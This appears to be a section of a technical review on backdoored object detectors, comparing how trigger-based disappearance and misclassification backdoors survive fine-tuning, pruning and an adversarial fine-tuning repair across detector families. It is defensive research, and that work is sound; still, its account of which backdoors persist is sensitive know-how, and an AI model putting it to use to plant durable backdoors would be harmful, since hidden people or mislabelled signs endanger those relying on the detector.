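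Huo and colleagues report that the attack can mislabel, misplace, add or remove objects, and that it works on various detectors and in physical environments. YOLO, FCOS and Faster R-CNN all use non-maximum suppression. DETR, DINO and the CenterNet that represents objects as points don't, so a weakness in non-maximum suppression doesn't follow the usual division into one-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors. If the attack also succeeds on a transformer detector without this step, some other part of the network must contribute to it.

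## Whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning

Most detector owners download weights that someone else trained on a large dataset and then fine-tune them, which means continuing the training on their own images. Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor in those weights, whether or not the owner intends it to.

Users fine-tune a detector to find new classes or work in new scenes, and have no reason to suspect a backdoor. They often have thousands of images, change the list of classes, and stop when accuracy is good enough. Defenders fine-tune to remove a suspected backdoor. They may have only a hundred images known to be clean, but they keep the classes and can change the training procedure. Neither group knows the trigger, so their images almost certainly don't contain it.

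### Why clean images leave the trigger's effect alone

Suppose the last layer of a detector scores "person" by taking the dot product w · h of its weights w and the features h, which a sigmoid turns into a score between 0 and 1. An ordinary person produces features c with w · c = 3, a score of 0.95. The trigger adds features t with w · t = −6. A triggered person gets 3 − 6 = −3, a score of 0.05, so the detector misses them.

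The owner now fine-tunes on clean images of people. Each one changes the weights by a small multiple of c,

w ← w + η · (1 − 0.95) · c,

where η is the learning rate. The trigger's contribution w · t changes by η · 0.05 · (c · t). If the trigger's features don't overlap with those of ordinary people, c · t is zero, and the trigger still subtracts 6 however long the owner trains. Training can raise the ordinary person's sum, but it would have to double from 3 to 6 before the triggered person reached a score of 0.5. Clean images hardly push in that range, because the ordinary score is already above 0.95.

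Most training also includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including the weights that respond to the trigger. Thirty passes through 100 images in batches of 16 take about 210 steps. At a learning rate of 0.001 and the common decay setting of 0.0001, decay shrinks the weights by well under 0.1% over those steps.

In their analysis of BadDet+, Dunnett and colleagues assume this separation between trigger features and clean features, and use it to argue that the backdoor barely affects clean accuracy. The same assumption implies that clean training barely affects the backdoor. They do not measure how well the assumption holds, and it is unlikely to hold exactly, because a blue trigger shares features with blue road signs. Fine-tuning also usually changes the layers that compute the features, not just the last one, so the backdoor will probably weaken somewhat.

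Freezing layers and replacing the class layer, two common steps in fine-tuning, probably have different effects in each family. This is an inference from the designs, because no study of fine-tuning has compared the families on this. A frozen layer keeps whatever part of the backdoor it holds. Replacing the class layer removes any part of the backdoor stored in its old weights, because the new layer starts from random weights and learns only from clean images. But if the layers below give a person with the trigger the features of empty background, the new layer will learn to classify those features as background too.

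In YOLOv3, the last layer outputs the box, the objectness score and the class scores together. Going from 20 classes to 22 widens this layer from 75 outputs per grid cell to 81. A user who replaces the whole layer also replaces the weights that compute the objectness score, which a disappearance backdoor may rely on. FCOS has several convolutional layers used only for classification, and replacing the last one leaves the others in place. CenterNet needs a new layer for its heat maps but keeps the layers before it.

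Faster R-CNN needs a new class layer only in its second stage. The proposal network doesn't distinguish classes, so a user has no reason to replace it. If that network has learned not to propose a triggered person, a new class layer won't bring the detection back, because the layer never receives that person's crop. In DETR, the class layer holds about 24,000 of roughly 41 million weights, and replacing it leaves the encoder, the decoder and the object queries unchanged. DINO has another class layer that helps choose the starting boxes, and a careful user would replace that layer too.

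### Adapting a downloaded detector

Ma and colleagues tested adaptation on the CenterNet from their T-shirt study, which had learned its backdoor from poisoned labels alone. They simulated a user who downloads this 20-class detector and wants to add elephants and stop signs. They took 89 elephant examples and 69 stop sign examples from COCO. They also added 300 COCO examples of each existing class to the VOC images, so the fine-tuning data included many correctly labelled people.

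Fine-tuning ran for 50 epochs with every reused layer frozen, then for another 50 with all layers trainable. The last layer was not reused because its size had to change. The share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer of the blue shirt fell from 98.95% to 78.54%. The table's averages by setting are calculated from the paper's figures for individual clips.

| Setting (number of clips) | Distance from camera | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
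|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors (3) | 1–2 m | 100% | 100% |
| Rotating camera (1) | up to 1 m | 100% | 100% |
| Corridor (1) | up to 5 m | 91.4% | 67.7% |
| Open outdoors (5) | up to 7 m | 98.4% | 70.8% |
| Car-park ramp (3) | up to 8 m | 100% | 77.8% |
| Basketball court (3) | up to 10 m | 100% | 67.1% |
| All 16 clips | | 98.95% | 78.54% |

Fine-tuning did not weaken the backdoor in the four clips filmed from close up. In the other twelve, the average rate fell from 98.6% to 71.4%. The worst result was a drop from 97.1% to 52.6% in a clip where the wearer turns by as much as 90 degrees. Fine-tuning seems to have weakened the response mainly where the bear is small or seen at an angle. The extra photographs from COCO may also have made the detector better at finding distant people. The study doesn't include a clean CenterNet adapted in the same way and run on the same clips, which would help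 to separate the two explanations.

With a new last layer trained on clean images, the detector still missed the wearer in most frames, so at least part of the backdoor must lie in the layers below, which produce the features. The test covers only one detector and one training run, and other one-stage detectors might keep more or less of the backdoor.

In 2022, Chan and colleagues ran a similar test on a two-stage detector, Faster R-CNN, and a one-stage detector, YOLOv3. They trained both on poisoned COCO images, then fine-tuned them on clean VOC images at a lower learning rate. All 20 VOC classes have a counterpart among COCO's 80. The table gives the attack success rate on COCO before fine-tuning and on VOC afterwards.

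| Attack goal | Faster R-CNN, before | Faster R-CNN, after | YOLOv3, before | YOLOv3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger produces a phantom person | 95.4% | 93.8% | 95.8% | 92.1% |
| Triggered people vanish | 80.0% | 63.0% | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| Triggered objects become "person" | 62.8% | 18.1% | 59.4% | 17.6% |
| One trigger turns all objects into "person" | 47.4% | 13.9% | 48.5% | 14.5% |

The drops are hard to interpret because the test images also changed, and COCO has more small objects than VOC. A better comparison is the same attack planted directly in VOC, which made triggered people vanish from Faster R-CNN in 67.3% of cases and from YOLOv3 in 55.3%. The disappearance backdoor inherited from COCO was nearly as strong, at 63.0% and 50.9%. The misclassification backdoor was much weaker after fine-tuning, succeeding on 18% of objects in both detectors, compared with 88.2% and 75.7%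 when planted directly.

The attacker's goal mattered far more than the family of detector. Chan and colleagues attribute the sharp decline of the misclassification attack to differences between the datasets' classes. In VOC, "tv" includes computer monitors and laptops, which COCO labels separately or not at all, and the trigger made the detector label only 5% of VOC's "tv" objects as people. For cars, which look alike in both datasets, it still worked on 38%. Even that is far below the disappearance rates, so mismatched classes can't be the whole reason. Fine-tuning on VOC also strengthens the link between each object's appearance and its real class, which a misclassification trigger has to overcome but a trigger that creates a phantom person does not.

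After fine-tuning, the detectors with the disappearance backdoor performed well enough on clean VOC images not to raise suspicion, with an mAP of 78.6 for Faster R-CNN and 82.2 for YOLOv3. When the trigger was present, average precision for "person" dropped from 85.9 to 34.4 for Faster R-CNN and from 86.8 to 52.1 for YOLOv3.

### Removal by ordinary fine-tuning

A defender who doesn't need new classes can fine-tune on clean images to try to remove the backdoor. Luo and colleagues tested this on a Faster R-CNN with their zero-size-box backdoor, using 10% of the clean test images and the same learning rate as in training. Afterwards, mAP on triggered images was still below 15, against 35.2 for a clean detector, and they concluded that the attack resists this defence.

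This is weak evidence that objects stayed hidden, because the attack produces phantom boxes, which also lower mAP. Luo and colleagues didn't count missing objects before or after fine-tuning, so the surviving effect may have been the phantom boxes.

In the BadDet+ study, Dunnett and colleagues counted objects. They fine-tuned backdoored sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, about 2% and 4% of the training set, and repeated each test ten times with different random images. They used both ordinary and sharpness-aware fine-tuning. At each step, the sharpness-aware method calculates the direction that raises the loss most and shifts the weights a short distance that way. It then calculates the correction at the shifted point and applies it to the original weights. The detector therefore has to work well at nearby weights too, which tends to move it further from where it began.

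Before fine-tuning, the BadDet+ disappearance attack hid 84% to 98% of triggered signs, depending on the detector and the placement of the trigger. After fine-tuning, it still hid more than 40% in most cases, even with 100 clean images, across Faster R-CNN, FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO. Fine-tuning may have weakened the attack considerably, since a fall from 95% to 45% would fit these results, but in most cases it left the detectors far from repaired.

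The detectors differed more under misclassification attacks. The backdoor from poisoned labels alone generally survived better than the one planted with the BadDet+ penalty, except on FCOS, where the penalty made the backdoor more durable. FCOS was also the only detector on which a defence clearly worked. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning weakened the label-only backdoor enough that Dunnett and colleagues no longer count it as a serious threat.

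FCOS's results before the defence don't explain this well. Its label-only backdoor often left the real class in place, but Faster R-CNN kept the real class even more often, and its backdoor persisted. BadDet+ may have usually faded faster because Dunnett and colleagues added it by fine-tuning an already trained clean detector. The backdoored weights may therefore lie close to the clean ones, and a little more clean training could undo the change. They did not test this explanation.

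In their next study, on repairing detectors, Dunnett and colleagues used more images. They fine-tuned FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO on 500 clean VOC images or 100 clean sign images, about 5% of each training set, and repeated the test with five random selections. After ordinary fine-tuning, the median attack success rate across detectors and attacks was 94.5% on VOC and 72.2% on signs. The rate was higher on VOC despite five times as many images, perhaps because the trigger there was always in the centre of the object, while the sign detectors had learned triggers in random places, which usually gave weaker backdoors even before fine-tuning.

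They also tried pruning, but had to delete more than 50% of the channels in YOLOv5, 60% in DINO and 70% in FCOS to push the attack success rate below 50%, and by then clean accuracy had collapsed. Pruning also did not restore the real class on triggered objects. Under the disappearance attack, the pruned detectors missed more objects, as one would expect when a detector stops working.

### Fine-tuning against a stand-in trigger

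Adversarial fine-tuning, first developed for image classifiers, creates a substitute for the missing trigger. The defender searches for a faint change to a clean image that makes the model fail, then trains the model to give the right answer anyway. A backdoored model already has a weakness that a small pattern can exploit, so the search tends to find patterns that exploit that weakness. The version for detectors that Dunnett and colleagues published in May 2026 needs only the suspect detector and the small clean dataset.

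Each step begins with one object in a clean image. Under the better of two selection rules, this must be an object that the detector already finds correctly, preferably with high confidence. Otherwise the search might just exploit an object that the detector could barely detect. The search then changes the pixels inside that object's box by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, in 30 small updates.

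The defender doesn't know whether the backdoor hides objects or mislabels them, so the search pursues both. Let τ be the score threshold, s_real the score of the object's real class, s_wrong the highest score of any other class, and s_max the highest score of all. The two goals are

- misclassification: make softplus(τ − s_wrong) small, which raises a wrong class above the threshold
- disappearance: make softplus(s_max − τ) small, which pushes every class below it

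where softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ), a smooth function that is small for negative x and grows for positive x. The search weights the two goals by how close each is to success. An extra penalty on the misclassification goal discourages scores that are spread over several wrong classes, since a real backdoor normally favours one.

Suppose an object has s_real = 0.55 and s_wrong = 0.05, with a threshold of 0.5. The disappearance loss is 0.72 and the misclassification loss is 0.94, so disappearance is closer and gets 56% of the weight. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, neither goal can get more than about 62% at this threshold. This contradicts Dunnett and colleagues' description of the weighting as nearly all-or-nothing when one goal is clearly easier. The search therefore follows a mixture of the two goals even when the backdoor serves only one of them.

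### Why the repair looks only at matched predictions

The search and the repair both use only the predictions that the detector's label assignment matches to the chosen object. The other predictions, which number in the thousands in a dense detector, would add their own gradients to the update of the image or the weights and could obscure most of the object's signal. For example, if their combined gradient is four times as long as the object's and perpendicular to it, the cosine between the total gradient and the object's is 1/√17, or about 0.24.

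How many predictions match depends on the family. One-to-one matching leaves a single query for DETR and DINO, while FCOS and YOLOv5 can match several predictions to one object. For the person in the earlier worked example, these were about 78 in FCOS and up to 15 in YOLOv5. (In this later study, Dunnett and colleagues group YOLOv5 with FCOS, and no longer with DINO.)

The repair then trains the detector on the clean image and the altered one with its ordinary loss, plus an extra term:

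λ · average over matched predictions of [softplus(τ − s_real) + softplus(s_wrong − τ)].

The first part raises the real class's score above the threshold, and the second pushes the scores of wrong classes below it. Without the second part, a detector could restore the "stop" box but keep the "speed limit" box beside it. The constant λ, which sets the strength of the extra term, is 0.1 for FCOS and DINO and 0.01 for YOLOv5.

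DINO's matching got in the way of its repair, although one would expect a single matched query to make it the easiest detector to repair, since the whole correction goes to the prediction that matters. The matching depends on class scores, which the search changes. Under the simplified matching cost used earlier for DETR, a query with a "person" score of 0.9 and a box error of 0.2 has a cost of −0.7, so it is matched ahead of a second query with a score of 0.3 and an error of 0.1, whose cost is −0.2. Once the search has cut the first query's score to 0.2, its cost rises to 0 and the second query becomes the match. The search then starts changing the second query's prediction and leaves the first half altered.

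Dunnett and colleagues replaced DINO's one-to-one matching during the search with a rule that counts every prediction overlapping the object by more than 0.5. This change significantly reduced the attack success rate, restored the real class more often, and slightly improved clean accuracy.

The detectors needed different treatment in other respects too:

| Choice during repair | FCOS | YOLOv5 | DINO |
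|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the backbone frozen | Slightly better | Much better against misclassification | Little difference |
| Search against the original backdoored weights or the partly repaired ones | Original | Original | Partly repaired |
| Sensitivity to the size of the pixel change | High | High | Low |

In YOLOv5, training only the layers after the backbone removed more of the backdoor than training every layer, so freezing the backbone did not protect the backdoor. The later layers may have contained the backdoor, or they may have learned to compensate for poisoned features from the backbone. The CenterNet result suggests that a backdoor in the features can survive a change of the last layer, but the fine-tuning in that case was not meant to counter a trigger.

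On the second choice, Dunnett and colleagues think FCOS and YOLOv5 forget the early repair when the search keeps adjusting to their new weights. They suggest that DINO may forget less easily, or that its transformer may be more sensitive to such patterns and so benefit from fresh ones.

### What the repair achieved

The next table gives medians over FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO with about 5% clean data. The true detection rate covers only the misclassification attacks. The last figure in each cell is clean mAP after repair as a share of the backdoored detector's clean mAP.

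| Method | VOC: ASR, TDR, clean mAP kept | Signs: ASR, TDR, clean mAP kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.5%, 9.8%, 98% | 72.2%, 35.9%, 105% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 94.8%, 15.6%, 100% | 65.3%, 42.7%, 93% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 94.7%, 9.2%, 97% | 74.7%, 34.8%, 107% |
| Adversarial, maximising the class loss | 25.4%, 56.5%, 95% | 5.9%, 91.2%, 95% |
| Adversarial, two goals, without the extra repair term | 49.0%, 71.1%, 97% | 18.3%, 89.2%, 98% |
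| Adversarial, two goals, with the extra repair term | 16.3%, 67.6%, 90% | 3.7%, 86.1%, 91% |

The fourth row uses a simpler search that maximizes the detector's class loss on the matched predictions, and it also includes the extra repair term. Every adversarial variant did far better than the older methods. The strongest version reduces clean mAP by about a tenth, so a detector that scores 58 would drop to about 52, which an owner would notice.

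The medians mix two misclassification attacks with one disappearance attack, and this flatters the strongest version. Separated by goal, its results are much less even:

| Search with two goals | VOC, misclassification | VOC, disappearance | Signs, misclassification | Signs, disappearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra repair term | 64.9% | 36.4% | 23.9% | 13.8% |
| With the extra repair term | 12.6% | 37.9% | 1.4% | 25.1% |

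The extra term removes most of what is left of a misclassification backdoor, but it does not weaken a disappearance backdoor on VOC and makes it worse on signs. This is odd, because the term should lift hidden objects back above the threshold. The accompanying loss of clean accuracy may cancel the benefit. When Dunnett and colleagues strengthened the term for FCOS, disappearances increased, which they attribute to general damage to the detector. Simply maximising the class loss hid fewer signs, about 9% to 11% in all its variants.

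Some of the 38% on VOC may again be ordinary misses, for which the study gives no baseline. In the misclassification results on VOC, about 13% of triggered objects carry the attacker's class after the strongest repair, while about 32% lack their real one. Many objects therefore seem to have lost the false label without regaining the true one, which would make a person in front of a car little safer.

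Cutting the clean data weakened the two-goal version less than the simpler search. Dunnett and colleagues reduced the clean sets to a quarter of their size, leaving about 125 VOC images or 25 sign images. With the two-goal version, the median attack success rate rose from 16.3% to 26.9% on VOC and from 3.7% to 10.8% on signs. With the simpler search, it rose from 5.9% to 43.3% on signs.

The COCO tests covered only FCOS and DINO, with 1,000 clean images, and the median attack success rate stayed below 33%. Results varied more than on VOC, and the proposed explanation is that a detector with a lower mAP makes mistakes unrelated to the backdoor, which the search finds first. Results on the photographed signs were mostly close to those on pasted triggers, but the true detection rate varied more widely and some repaired detectors did badly.

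The repair takes little computing time. On one H100 graphics processor, a batch of eight images took about 2 seconds for YOLOv5, 2.3 for FCOS and 4.9 for DINO, and the search took up nearly all of that time. Thirty passes through 100 sign images would take about half an hour with DINO. A defender could try several settings, but would have trouble choosing among them without knowing the trigger, since clean accuracy is a poor indicator of whether the backdoor is gone.

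The method also covers only backdoors that act on an existing object. It does not cover those that create phantom objects out of background, the type that survived adaptation best in the 2022 experiment.

### Combinations without a test

These five studies apply each kind of fine-tuning to a different set of detectors. Each entry lists the data used to test the fine-tuned detectors.

| Detector | Adaptation to new data | Ordinary fine-tuning to remove a backdoor | Adversarial fine-tuning |
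|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | VOC | No test | No test |
| YOLOv5 | No test | Signs, VOC | Signs, VOC |
| CenterNet | T-shirt videos | No test | No test |
| FCOS | No test | Signs, VOC | Signs, VOC, COCO |
| Faster R-CNN | VOC | Signs, COCO | No test |
| DETR | No test | No test | No test |
| DINO | No test | Signs, VOC | Signs, VOC, COCO |

The first column includes no transformer detectors, although users often adapt downloaded ones. DINO is the most important omission because it learned the backdoor from deleted boxes more readily than any other detector. The repair study planted its disappearance backdoors only with BadDet+, so it didn't test whether adversarial fine-tuning removes the one that DINO learns from deleted boxes alone.

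Faster R-CNN is missing from the last column because it has two sets of matched predictions, the anchors in the proposal network and the crops in the second stage, and a repair would have to choose one or treat both. If the proposal network has stopped proposing a triggered person, correcting only the crops would do little, because few of them would contain that person. Zhang avoids this choice by replacing a whole module, but the evidence for that method, like the evidence from Luo and colleagues' experiment, is based on average precision.

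A direct comparison of the families would train FCOS, Faster R-CNN and DINO on the same poisoned images, fine-tune each on the same new classes, and count missed objects in the same test photographs before and after fine-tuning. Clean versions of all three, fine-tuned in the same way, would show how many of the misses are ordinary errors. The comparison would also need to start from backdoors of similar strength, which poisoned labels alone do not produce. For example, Faster R-CNN trained on signs with deleted boxes would have almost no backdoor for fine-tuning to remove.
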